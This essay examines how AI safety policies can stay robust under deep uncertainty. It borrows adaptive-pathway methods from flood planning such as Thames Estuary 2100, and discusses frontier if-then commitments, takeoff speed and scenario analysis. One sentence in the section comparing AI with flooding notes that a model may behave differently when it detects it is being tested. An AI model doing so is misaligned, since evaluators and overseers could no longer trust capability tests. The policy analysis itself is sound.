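# Designing AI safety policies that hold up across deeply uncertain futures

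## Deep uncertainty and conditional safety commitments

AI safety policies are rules that governments and AI developers adopt to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. They include tests for dangerous abilities, security around the systems and limits on who may use them. Governments and developers have to choose these rules now, although experts disagree about how fast AI will advance, who will control the most capable systems and what kind of technology they will be. Planners of flood defenses, water supplies and climate policy have faced a similar difficulty for decades. Their approach, known as decision making under deep uncertainty, is to look for policies that give acceptable results in many different futures, and to write down in advance what to watch and when to change course. Since 2023, several AI developers have published safety policies that similarly tie future actions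 to specified conditions.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

A fire insurer faces ordinary risk. It cannot know which houses will burn, but it can estimate from long records how many will, and set its prices accordingly. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) traces the distinction between risk and uncertainty to the economist Frank Knight. In 1921, Knight separated risk, which people can calculate as the probability of an event times the loss it would cause, from uncertainty, which they cannot calculate.

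When analysts know the odds, the standard method is to list the possible futures, give each future $j$ a probability $p_j$, work out the value $u_{ij}$ that policy $i$ would yield in that future, and choose the policy with the highest expected value, $\sum_j p_j u_{ij}$. Under deep uncertainty, analysts lack the inputs for this method. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the American research institute RAND, defined deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the forces shaping the future interact, how probable the outcomes are, or how to value them. Analysts need an agreed model to work out $u_{ij}$ and agreed odds to set $p_j$. Even if an outcome is perfectly known, parties who want different things will value it differently.

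The words "cannot agree" mean that a group may be in deep uncertainty even when each member feels quite sure of the future.

The Channel Tunnel, which opened in 1994, shows what happens when planners treat deep uncertainty as if it were calculable. Several studies forecast the tunnel's passenger traffic, but most left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price cuts ferry operators would make in response to the tunnel. Twenty years after opening, it still carried fewer passengers than forecast, and in 2017 the total was about 21 million. Marchau and colleagues call the consequences for the project devastating. A margin of error around the traffic forecast would have helped little, because a margin computed within a model does not account for competitors the model leaves out.

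Some in climate research argue that when experts decline to assign odds to future scenarios, non-experts will assign their own, and do it worse. This is a fair point, and Lempert and colleagues do use probabilities in their approach. They introduce them late, once the analysis has narrowed the list of uncertainties that matter, and then ask how different the odds would have to be to change the conclusion.

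### Deadlock and brittle plans

A plan that rests on a single forecast may never be adopted, because the people deciding on it may disagree about the forecast. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 units today, prevents a loss of 100 if very capable AI arrives within five years, and is worth nothing otherwise. It is worth buying if the probability of early arrival is above 10 percent. An official who puts that probability at 30 percent will want to buy the safeguard, while a colleague who puts it at 2 percent will refuse. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and no available evidence can settle which estimate is right.

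The dispute gets worse and ends in deadlock when the parties have interests at stake. People understand which assumptions favor which policies, so each side will try to choose probabilities that support the position it already holds, as Lempert and colleagues argue. Opponents of a policy can also attack the prediction behind it without engaging with the policy itself, which may be sounder than the prediction.

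Agreement on a forecast carries a different danger, because the resulting plan fits one future closely and may fail in others. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, told Congress that he had found a flaw in his model of how the world works, after at least forty years of evidence that it worked exceptionally well. Policymakers who had trusted similar assumptions were poorly prepared for the crisis.

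Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, observed that people facing deep uncertainty often do nothing, or take steps that make the long-term outlook worse. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies this to AI, arguing that policymakers who insist on predicting before they act will either become gridlocked over their assumptions or be overconfident in them.

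### What experts disagree about in AI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the state of forecasts in early 2026 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Language models drafted most of this RAND report and the researchers checked it, so it is more useful as a guide to who predicted what than as new evidence.

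Estimates of when advanced AI will arrive span decades. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, published in 2025, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. In a survey one year earlier, it was 2060. Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, predicted in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one or two years.

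None of these sources is clearly the most reliable. The survey answers predate several generations of AI models, and rewording such questions can move the median by ten to fifteen years. Company leaders see unreleased systems that outsiders do not, but their firms also make very large investments that depend on short timelines. Estimates from the different methods have all moved earlier over the past five years, and Sarma and colleagues treat that shift as a real signal. Experts can therefore describe a range of plausible futures, but they cannot agree on how likely each one is.

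Another dispute is about takeoff, meaning how, and how fast, AI will go from roughly human-level to much more capable. In the gradual view, AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, and only later dramatically, giving governments years to watch and respond. In the rapid view, AI systems that automate most AI research could compress years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory before outsiders notice. In a third view, shortages of hardware, data or ideas will hold progress back, perhaps for a decade or more after AI can do all of the research. The speed of takeoff may matter more for policy than the date human-level AI arrives, because a plan to wait for evidence and then act needs time between the evidence and the harm.

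Researchers also disagree about the paradigm, the technical approach that will produce the most capable systems. Some expect scaling up current methods to be enough. Others, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, think today's language models lack abilities such as planning and that a different design will be needed. These disagreements are about how the system works, the first part of the definition of deep uncertainty. People also differ in their values. A government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may still weigh security against innovation differently.

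Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. More study may narrow some of these gaps, but waiting for it can make a policy less effective. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that the case for intervening in AI could weaken over time, as it can in a pandemic. Border closures do the most good early, when officials know least, and may no longer work once the facts are clear.

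### Robust and adaptive policies

In 1982, while a British task force sailed toward the Falkland Islands, skeptics at RAND challenged colleagues to predict the coming war with the computer combat simulations they had built. The modelers declined, saying their models gave insight, not predictions, and the skeptics wondered what such insight was worth. Robert Lempert, who tells the story in the book by Marchau and colleagues, thinks the skeptics should instead have asked whether the models could help the British decide which forces to bring and how to use them.

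This change of question leads to the idea of a robust policy, one that performs acceptably in most or all of the futures considered, though it may be best in none. In whatever future does arrive, some other policy would probably have done better, but people who disagree about the future can still agree on a robust one. Sarma and colleagues suggest that a government's own technical expertise and its capacity to test AI systems are investments of this kind, useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through an entirely different technology. This is their reasoned judgment, and they did not test the policies against a set of modeled futures.

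Few fixed policies can do well in every future, so robust policies are often adaptive. An adaptive policy specifies the actions to take now, the information that would signal a need for change, and the further actions its owners will take if that information arrives. Popper and colleagues give the example of a safety valve in climate policy, which secures cuts in emissions but keeps them from becoming too expensive. Flood planners have gone further and map whole sequences of measures, each to be adopted when the one before it stops working.

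Actions that impose little burden, are useful in nearly every future, or take a long time to prepare start at once. Actions that are burdensome and make sense only in some futures stay in reserve, with enough preparation that someone can carry them out when needed.

A rule is not adaptive in this sense merely because its makers can amend it. Kolt and colleagues examined how four prominent AI governance frameworks can change. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, allows officials to amend certain provisions, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the US executive order of October 2023. Kolt and colleagues found no statement in any of the four frameworks of what information should prompt a change. They do not consider this necessarily a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency also fail. But it means that a regulator under such a framework must decide, as events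 unfold, both whether something has gone wrong and what to do about it.

### If-then commitments

AI developers have tried to settle some of those decisions beforehand. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model can do X, the developer will have safeguard Y in place or hold back. The idea took shape in 2023, when Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to define such policies and argue for them in public. The first companies adopted them late that year. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky's essay for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning at length. In a further piece that December, Karnofsky (2024) described significant interest in these commitments among industry leaders and governments.

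The essay works through one example in detail. The "if" is a model that could guide a malicious person with no relevant expertise, and perhaps 50,000 dollars and six months to spend, to a substantial chance (Karnofsky suggests more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from extracting such help. The developer must also store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

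Both officials from the earlier example would gain from a commitment of this form, and neither would have to give up a forecast. Buying the safeguard today was worth 20 units to the one who expects early arrival (0.3 × 100 − 10) and minus 8 to the doubter (0.02 × 100 − 10). A promise to buy it only when testing shows that the danger is near is worth 27 units to the first official, or 0.3 × (100 − 10), and 1.8 to the doubter, or 0.02 × (100 − 10). The Carnegie Endowment essay likewise argues, without the numbers, that those who expect the capability soon can expect safeguards soon, and that those who doubt it will ever come can expect to pay for little more than testing.

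But the arithmetic holds only if the safeguard will be ready in time. If it takes two years to build and the warning comes six months before it is needed, the promise may be useless, and the official who expects to need the safeguard early has good reason to want work to begin now.

A developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities in its models to required safeguards is called a frontier safety framework, "frontier" meaning the most capable models of the day. By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a fairly detailed one, and sixteen companies had announced that they would set up something similar by the AI summit in France in 2025. The three frameworks of 2024 differed in how much they fixed in advance:

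- Anthropic defined a ladder of AI Safety Levels, modeled loosely on the rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level required stricter safety and security measures than the one below, and the company committed itself to pause if it could not meet them.
- OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. After safeguards, it could deploy only models rated medium or below, and continue developing only those rated high or below.
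- Google DeepMind defined Critical Capability Levels and listed possible safeguards, but did not yet specify which safeguard went with which level. The company would decide case by case.

These documents already have the form of an adaptive policy. Each developer monitors its capability test results, decides which result will trigger action, and specifies at least the kind of action that follows. Mengesha says the companies use such triggers effectively, but notes that each trigger operates within a single company and covers one type of hazard. No framework covers, for example, a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems, which would require several organizations to respond together. Some models have since reached or approached the thresholds, which tests whether developers will keep their promises.

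Conditional commitments have limits, as their supporters concede. Karnofsky expected that voluntary promises alone would not keep companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he thought the approach was a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes binding states to commitments of this type, an idea it credits to a policy paper in *Science* by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. A critic of the proposal replied that this amounts to racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop there.

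Sarma and colleagues at RAND raise a more basic doubt about if-then commitments. AI systems have already passed milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, and none of them changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify beforehand, and people dispute what they mean once a system crosses them. The researchers would therefore use triggers to prompt a fresh assessment, for example when AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, and would leave the response open. This avoids committing anyone to a foolish action, but it leaves people to argue over the response at the worst time, after a trigger has been reached. If-then commitments are meant to settle that argument in advance.

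Planners who want an adaptive plan for AI safety therefore have to decide which policies perform acceptably across the futures that informed people consider plausible, including those the planners themselves think unlikely. They also have to decide where to set the points at which to change course. If these points come too late, the safeguard will not be ready when the danger arrives, and if they come too early, false alarms will make people less willing to act on the next one.

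## How flood planners build plans that change course

When the Netherlands received new national climate scenarios in 2006, officials had to change regulations and update every strategic plan based on the old ones. The government wanted a planning method that depended less on the latest scenarios. Dutch researchers reversed the usual order by first asking how much change each measure could withstand before it stopped working, and then using scenarios to estimate when that would happen. For example, a dike that protects a town against half a meter of sea-level rise will do so whether the rise takes 40 years or 140.

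In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and three colleagues developed this idea into a complete method, Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways. Marchau and colleagues devote one chapter of their book to the method and another to its use in New Zealand.

### Tipping points, dates and routes

The planners begin with a measurable goal. Suppose the council of a small harbor town wants to keep the yearly chance of a flood in the town center below 1 in 1,000 until 2125. For each option, the town's engineers work out how far the sea would have to rise before the town missed that goal. This rise is the option's adaptation tipping point. Measured from the 2025 sea level, it is 0.2 meters for the present sea wall, 0.5 meters for a higher wall, and 1 meter for a movable barrier across the harbor mouth. Moving the low-lying districts uphill would work at any sea level the council needs to consider.

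The engineers need scenarios to turn these heights into dates. If the sea rises steadily by $r$ meters a year, a measure with a tipping point of $h$ meters fails in the year $2025 + h/r$. The table below uses a slow rise of 4 millimeters a year and a fast rise of 10. The town is invented, but both rates are realistic. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a monitoring report by England's Environment Agency, states that the sea at the mouth of the Thames rose by about 3.6 millimeters a year between 1990 and 2018. In the high scenario the agency plans for, the rise would average a little over 10 millimeters a year from 1990 to 2100.

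| Measure | Works until the sea has risen by | Fails in a slow rise | Fails in a fast rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present wall | 0.2 m | 2075 | 2045 |
| Raise the wall | 0.5 m | 2150 | 2075 |
| Build a movable barrier | 1.0 m | 2275 | 2125 |
| Move low-lying districts uphill | no limit in this range | never | never |

The date when the raised wall fails varies by 75 years depending on how fast the water rises, but the tipping point stays at 0.5 meters. When climate scientists revise their projections, the council has to recalculate the dates but can keep the rest of its work. Analysts in real studies run many possible futures through a model instead of assuming a steady rise, and they report a range of dates for each measure.

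The planners then draw a diagram that looks like a metro map. Each measure is a line that runs as far as its tipping point, with stations where the council can change to another line. From the present wall, the council can change to the raised wall, the barrier or the move uphill. From the raised wall, it can still change to the barrier or the move uphill, but it cannot return to an earlier measure.

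Next, the council compares the routes. In this example, raising the wall costs 50 million euros and building the barrier costs 400 million, ignoring interest. Going straight to the barrier costs 400 million by 2125 in either scenario. Raising the wall first costs 50 million if the sea rises slowly, because the town never needs the barrier before 2125, and 450 million if it rises fast. The gradual route therefore saves 350 million in a slow rise and costs 50 million more in a fast one. The council would prefer to skip raising the wall only if it thought the fast rise more than seven times as likely as the slow one.

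The saving disappears if somebody builds houses on the only site where the barrier could stand. The council therefore has to reserve the site now, even though it may not need a barrier for fifty years. It must also watch the sea and start each new measure early enough to finish before the old one fails. By 2035 the sea will have risen 4 centimeters in one scenario and 10 in the other. Average sea level is a better measure to watch than flooding in the town center, because floods reach the center too rarely to reveal a trend.

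The method's developers illustrate it with an invented river, the Waas, and real Dutch weather data. Low water stops boats there for 29 days in an average year, and the goal is about 7 days at most. The developers tested several measures in 30 possible futures, each a century long. Switching to small ships met the goal in all 30, and so did large-scale dredging. But the plan they preferred begins with small-scale dredging, which stops being enough later in the century. Starting with either of the other two would have locked the planners in. Small ships had a high initial cost, and large-scale dredging meant digging more than the river needed for decades. A measure that works in every future can be a poor first step if planners can start with a cheaper one and still switch later.

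### Actions taken at the start and actions held ready

Pathways deal with the order of large measures. Dynamic Adaptive Planning, an older method that Haasnoot and her colleagues drew on for theirs, deals with the specific ways a plan could go wrong. Warren Walker and others proposed it in 2001, and Walker, Vincent Marchau and Jan Kwakkel describe it in the 2019 book. Planners choose a basic plan, list the assumptions its success depends on, and attach an action to each weak point.

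They take some of these actions when the plan starts. Mitigating actions reduce harms that the plan is almost certain to cause. If the harbor town's higher wall will destroy a strip of salt marsh, the council creates new marsh elsewhere. Hedging actions protect against harms that might occur, as when the council reserves the barrier site in case the sea rises fast. Seizing actions use opportunities that are almost certain to arise. The harbor road needs rebuilding anyway, so the town raises the wall at the same time. With shaping actions, planners try to change the odds. The council might discourage new housing in the low-lying districts so that fewer people depend on the wall.

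The council takes other actions only when a signpost reaches its trigger. A defensive action protects the basic plan without changing it, such as extra maintenance after a run of storms. A corrective action changes the plan, such as raising the wall ten years early. A capitalizing action takes advantage of good news, such as postponing the barrier because the sea is rising more slowly. Reassessment is needed when the assumptions behind the plan have failed altogether. If a polar ice sheet began to collapse and scientists expected several meters of rise, the council would have to reconsider whether to defend the town where it stands.

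These labels are useful mainly because they make planners specify how large a response each warning permits. An operator can order extra maintenance, for example, but only the people who set the goal can abandon it.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Thames Barrier is a row of movable steel gates across the river in east London. It has protected the city from North Sea storm surges since the early 1980s, and its designers expected it to last until 2030. In 2002 the Environment Agency began a six-year project, costing about £16 million, to work out what should follow. It published the resulting plan, Thames Estuary 2100, in 2012.

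Reeder and Ranger's *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* describes the project team's method. The team first worked out how far water levels could rise before the existing walls, the Barrier and an improved Barrier would each stop giving enough protection. The last threshold was a rise of 5 meters, at which London would become difficult to protect in its present form and people might have to retreat from parts of it. The team then turned to climate scenarios. Its initial worst case was a 4.2-meter increase in extreme water levels by 2100. Later modeling lowered the worst case to 2.7 meters and put the most likely increase at 0.9 meters.

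Scientists still disagree widely about the more distant future. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) describes a study by Britain's Met Office and the University of Bristol that projects 0.4 to 0.6 meters of sea-level rise around Britain by 2100. In the study's worst case, with unstable ice sheets, the rise could exceed 15 meters by 2300.

All the routes begin in the same way. The agency keeps the present defenses in repair and raises the walls downstream of the Barrier. Later it has to choose among the four approaches in *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), a fact sheet on the plan:

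- improve the existing Barrier so that it can hold back higher surges;
- let surges spill onto four areas of marsh, which lowers the water at the Barrier and prolongs its life;
- build a new barrier farther downstream;
- build a barrier with locks, which could close on ordinary high tides as well as in storms and still let ships through.

The agency uses measured thresholds to decide when to change the plan. Downstream walls have to keep out storm surges, so the agency looks at the water level that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year. Upstream walls have to keep out ordinary high tides, because the Barrier stays open for those. The agency closes the gates when a tide would overtop the upstream walls, and it will have to do so more often as the sea rises. Beyond about 50 closures a year on average, it would have too little time for maintenance. The limit of 50 is partly a judgment,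 and an earlier planning diagram in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* used 70.

The table compares the deadlines of the 2012 plan with the current ones. Water levels are in meters above the national reference level.

| Measure | Complete it before | 2012 deadline | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream walls by 0.3 to 0.6 m | the 1-in-1,000 water level at Southend passes 5.24 m | 2040 | 2040 |
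| Raise upstream walls by 0.5 m | closures average 50 a year | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the future of the Barrier | design and construction have to begin | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working, and raise downstream walls by another 1 to 1.5 m | the 1-in-1,000 water level at the Barrier passes 6.5 m | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream walls by another 0.5 m | closures again average 50 a year | 2100 | 2090 |

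The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls, Barrier closures and public attitudes to flood risk. It checks them every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten. The first check, the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), found that the sea had risen by about 4.5 millimeters a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan had projected. The second confirmed that the rise was accelerating. The full review in 2023 set the new deadlines, which the agency explains in *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, but did not change the planned wall heights.

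The agency brought the upstream deadline forward by 15 years even though closures had shown no clear increase. Closures vary greatly, from five or fewer in most years to 50 in the stormy winter of 2013–14, and the Environment Agency found no statistically significant trend by 2021. The agency moved the deadline because its forecast had changed. It had adopted higher estimates of future sea-level rise and present-day high tides. It also had a new computer model, which Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, credit with the change of date. The model simulates a range of possible futures and includes the natural tidal cycles that increase closures in some years. Because the walls have to be ready before closures reach the limit, waiting for closures to increase would have left too little time to build.

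The agency had also underestimated how long it would take to plan the downstream upgrades. It had allowed 5 years and now allows 10 to 15. It moved the decision about the Barrier from 2050 to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval.

New cost estimates also overturned an earlier preference. In 2012 the two leading options were upgrading the Barrier and building a new one farther downstream at Long Reach. By 2023 the costs and benefits of the options had become so close that the Environment Agency decided to keep all the options open. Its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that the agency needs the right to land for every option until it chooses one, in an estuary where demand for land is very high. In Walker's terms, this is hedging. The plan also includes mitigating actions, such as new wetland to replace 58 hectares that planners expected the estuary to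 lose by 2025.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior agency officials had told ministers the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. According to The Greenwich Wire (2026), which summarized the report, the gates have been closing more often than anticipated, and closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build and would cost at least £20 billion. If it took the full 30 years, work on a barrier needed in 2050 should have started by 2020. The agency's published deadline is still 2070, and it said publicly only that it was assessing options for upgrading or replacing the Barrier.

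If the officials are right, the planners tracked rising storm tides closely but underestimated how soon the Barrier's gates could wear out. The 2070 deadline is the date by which storm tides will have become too high for the Barrier. But the gates may wear out before then, and they wear faster the more often they close. Raising the upstream walls would slow the wear, but the agency maintains only 12 percent of the estuary's fixed defenses. In *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, Rosanes mentions doubts inside the agency about whether it can get enough landowners to cooperate on the upstream work.

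### Dutch and New Zealand experience

The Dutch Delta Programme, which plans the country's flood protection and freshwater supply, helped develop the pathways method and adopted it. Its head, Wim Kuijken, said in 2010 that it sought flexibility and wanted to avoid "lock-in". In 2014 the programme published its main decisions and a preferred strategy for each region, and it planned a first review for 2020 and further reviews every six years. Pieter Bloemen, an editor of the 2019 book by Marchau and colleagues, was in charge of the first review. According to the book's biographical note, he was still developing a monitoring system to match the programme's adaptive approach, several years after the Dutch had committed themselves to adaptive strategies.

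In New Zealand, the difficulty was getting local government to use the method at all. Researchers working with the Greater Wellington Regional Council showed people how pathways work through a simulation game in which players make decisions over time as the climate changes. They also compared the costs of different pathways using a technique from finance that puts a value on being able to wait.

### Evidence that the method improves decisions

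The best evidence so far comes from the Thames. Reeder and Ranger report that when the worst case fell from 4.2 to 2.7 meters, the project team refined its plan but did not have to change any near-term recommendation. Dutch officials, by contrast, had to redo their plans in 2006 after the science was revised. The comparison favors pathways, though Reeder worked for the agency behind the Thames plan, and a worst case that becomes milder is an easy test. The 2023 review was a harder test because the news was mostly bad, and the agency moved its deadlines but kept the designs.

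This does not establish that London is safer, or has spent less, than it would have with an ordinary plan and regular updates. Nobody has compared the estuary with a similar one that used a conventional plan, and a competent agency would revise any plan when the projections changed. The method is mainly meant to ensure that planners switch pathways in good time, which they have not yet had to do on the Thames. The Environment Agency said when it announced the 2023 update that the estuary remained on the right pathway, and planners have yet to make the most important choice.

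The method's developers acknowledge other gaps. Research on which signals to monitor is at an early stage, and the ranking of routes by cost can change with the discount rate (the rate at which analysts mark down future costs) and with the dates at which measures fail. Most applications have been large, well-funded national studies. The developers also say planners have paid little attention to cases in which different parties control different measures and want different things, so that a route that suits one party may fail another. In AI, control and aims are normally divided in this way.

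### Where AI differs from flooding

The method's developers say it suits problems in which planners can put a measure in place quickly compared with the rate of change, and in which trends give some warning. Thames planners have allowed 30 years between choosing a barrier and needing it, and they check their indicators every five years. A five-year cycle that started in late 2023, when the first AI companies adopted if-then commitments, would not yet have reached its first check. A company can restrict access to a model within days, but building secure data centers or setting up a regulator takes years, which may be too slow for the method if AI progress is rapid.

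The sea also rises at the same rate whatever London decides. People do react to flood plans. The population of the protected area grew by 14 percent between 2009 and 2021, so a failure of the defenses would endanger more people. Rival AI developers have far stronger reasons to react. If one company promises to pause at a certain level of capability, a competitor may speed up to win its customers, and a government may hide how far its own program has come. The harbor town wrote down the possible futures first and then tested policies against them. An AI planner who does the same also has to ask how each policy would change what others do.

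Another problem is that people can influence some indicators. A tide gauge gives the same reading whether or not the council can afford a new wall. But a developer that faces expensive obligations once a model passes a test can choose an easier test, or try less hard to bring out what the model can do. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The closest equivalent on the Thames is the number of Barrier closures, which depends partly on the agency's own choices. The agency plans to stop using the Barrier against river floods by 2035, partly to keep closures under the limit. This is sensible, but it will make the closure count a less direct measure of the danger.

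The harbor town could also put all its measures on one scale, because each of them fails at some height of the sea. AI has no such single physical variable. Engineers can calculate the water level that will overtop a wall, but nobody can calculate how skilled in biology a model must be before the filters on its answers are no longer enough. The same safeguard might fail because the model improves, thieves copy it, or a rival releases a similar model without any safeguards. Planners could draw a separate map for each danger, but these maps, like the companies' single-hazard triggers, could miss dangers that arise in combination. Even on the Thames, where height is the main variable, wear on the gates may become a problem before the water level does.

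Finally, some errors in AI policy would be permanent. Britain could still build the Thames Barrier after the flood of 1953, but nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights once they have spread. This weakens the case for starting with a modest measure and switching later. In the harbor town, raising the wall first was the better choice unless the chance of a fast rise was above 87.5 percent. Now suppose that in a fast rise there is a 1 in 10 chance that the council switches too late and suffers a permanent loss worth 5 billion euros, which building the barrier at once would avoid. Raising the wall first then costs on average 550 million euros more than building the barrier at once if the rise is fast, and still saves 350 million if it is slow. The council should build the barrier at once if it puts the chance of a fast rise above about 39 percent.

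## Choosing the futures a policy must survive

The harbor town could test its plans against two scenarios because the outcome depended mostly on how fast the sea rose. AI planners face several uncertainties at once, and they have to choose a set of futures before they can test a policy. If the set is too narrow, a weak policy will pass. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not allow for people who spread a disease without having symptoms, as many did with COVID-19. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, use this case to argue for preparing for many scenarios. They also warn against picking scenarios by hand. In the 2000s, the US government used 15 scenarios to work out what its emergency services should be able to do. Twelve involved terrorism, which skewed the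 resulting list of capabilities.

A set of futures can be too large to use. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, thinks people can reason unaided about at most four to six uncertain features of the future. Three features matter especially for safety policy. The speed of takeoff determines how much warning there will be, the distribution of advanced AI determines how many parties a rule must bind, and the technical paradigm used to build it determines what regulators can measure.

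### Takeoff and warning time

Planners first have to agree on what counts as a fast AI takeoff. Sarma and colleagues compare two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. He calls minutes to days fast, months to years moderate, and decades or more slow. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, instead calls takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A three-year takeoff could therefore be moderate by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's.

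To see how the speed of takeoff affects a safety policy, suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build and must be ready when AI can do software tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of futures for British officials, cites METR's estimate that in February 2026 the best models could succeed at 12-hour tasks about half the time. That task length would have to double nearly four times to reach 160 hours.

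- If each doubling takes seven months, the average since 2019, planners have about 26 months.
- If it takes three months, roughly the pace since March 2024, they have 11.
- If AI systems take over AI research and the length doubles every two weeks, they have less than eight weeks.

The safeguard is ready in time only in the first case.

Some researchers doubt that a fast takeoff is possible where progress depends on physical experiments. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) tests the idea with a simulated search for discoveries. When discoveries were easy to find, even an agent acting at random soon found them, and superior intelligence made the search only 1.8 times faster. Intelligence helps much more when there are many possibilities and the results are noisy, but such searches also require many experiments. This is a good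 reason to expect new drugs or weapons to take longer than new software, but a weaker reason to expect delay in programming or mathematics, where a computer can often check the result. Planners should therefore keep a fast takeoff among the futures they consider.

### Distribution and the number of parties to bind

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) distinguishes three ways advanced AI could be distributed. One company or government program might have it, leading companies in several countries might have it at about the same time, or it might be open to anyone.

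If only one developer exists, a government has only one party to regulate, though outsiders may know little about what that developer is doing. If the developer is a government, there may be nobody to enforce the rules. With several developers, each will want proof that its rivals are keeping the same promise, so inspection becomes important. When anyone can run the technology, no agreement can cover everyone who matters. Policymakers then have to protect the likely targets, for example by fixing vulnerable software and screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

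The gap between the leading AI developers and everyone else also matters. The Government Office for Science reports that open-weight models match the best closed ones after about three months. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so if a company stops its new model from helping with weapons, the restriction may work for only about three months before a comparable model is available without it. In one of the office's scenarios, where two American companies dominate, the gap is 18 months.

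Even if there are many developers, they may all depend on the same suppliers. NVIDIA has about 92 percent of the market for graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, so governments could reach many developers by regulating a few chip companies.

### Paradigm and what regulators can measure

Controlling the chip supply works only as long as advanced AI needs a lot of chips. Many existing and proposed rules also treat the amount of computing used to train a model as a rough measure of how dangerous it might be. Developers know this figure before they can test the model, and large data centers are hard to hide.

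Kilian and colleagues list three possibilities for the paradigm: present methods may be enough, they may need an important addition, or researchers may have to find an entirely new approach. Regulators could probably keep counting chips in the first two cases, though they might need new tests for new abilities. A new approach could require just as much computing, but if it required little, a small group could train a dangerous system without buying anything unusual. Tests designed for language models might not work on the new kind of system, and it might not produce the written reasoning that some safeguards rely on.

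Changes within the present paradigm have already made the amount of computing used in training a less reliable measure. Until mid-2024, developers improved their models mainly by using more data and computing in the first stage of training. Since then, according to the Government Office for Science, the largest gains have come from later stages, and models now also give better answers when they use more computing per answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs.

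### Combining the conditions

Planners can build a set of futures from these dimensions by morphological analysis. They list a few conditions for each dimension, form every combination that takes one condition from each, and remove any combination with two conditions that are inconsistent with each other.

Suppose takeoff is either gradual or fast, developers are either few or many, and the paradigm is either today's or a new one that needs little computing. This gives eight possible futures. The new paradigm would be hard to confine to a few developers, because anyone who learned how it worked could copy it. If the planners rule out the combination of few developers and the new paradigm, they remove two futures, one with a gradual takeoff and one with a fast one. This is a judgment, since secrecy might keep the new paradigm in a few hands for some time. The planners should write it down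 so that others can challenge it.

The method saves more work as the number of dimensions grows. Kilian and colleagues used 14, including race dynamics, international governance and the region that leads in AI. Four of their dimensions have four conditions and ten have three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. (They report 47 conditions, but their lists add up to 46.) Nobody could read through 15 million futures, but a team could check the 981 possible pairs of conditions from separate dimensions one by one. Ruling out a single pair can remove more than a million combinations.

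### The 2022 expert survey

Kilian and colleagues, who worked at the US National Intelligence University, then asked people how likely each condition was and how much it would affect society and security. They approached universities, AI companies, risk analysts and online forums on AI safety, and received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact. Respondents ranged from people with basic knowledge to specialists. The table gives their average ratings, out of 100, for the three dimensions discussed here.

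| Condition | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 33 | 20 |
| Moderate takeoff that nobody controls | 55 | 60 |
| Moderate takeoff driven by competition | 55 | 50 |
| Fast takeoff | 45 | 88 |
| One developer | 38 | 75 |
| Leading companies in several countries | 66 | 56 |
| Open to anyone | 49 | 40 |
| Present paradigm | 50 | 76 |
| Present paradigm with additions | 72 | 42 |
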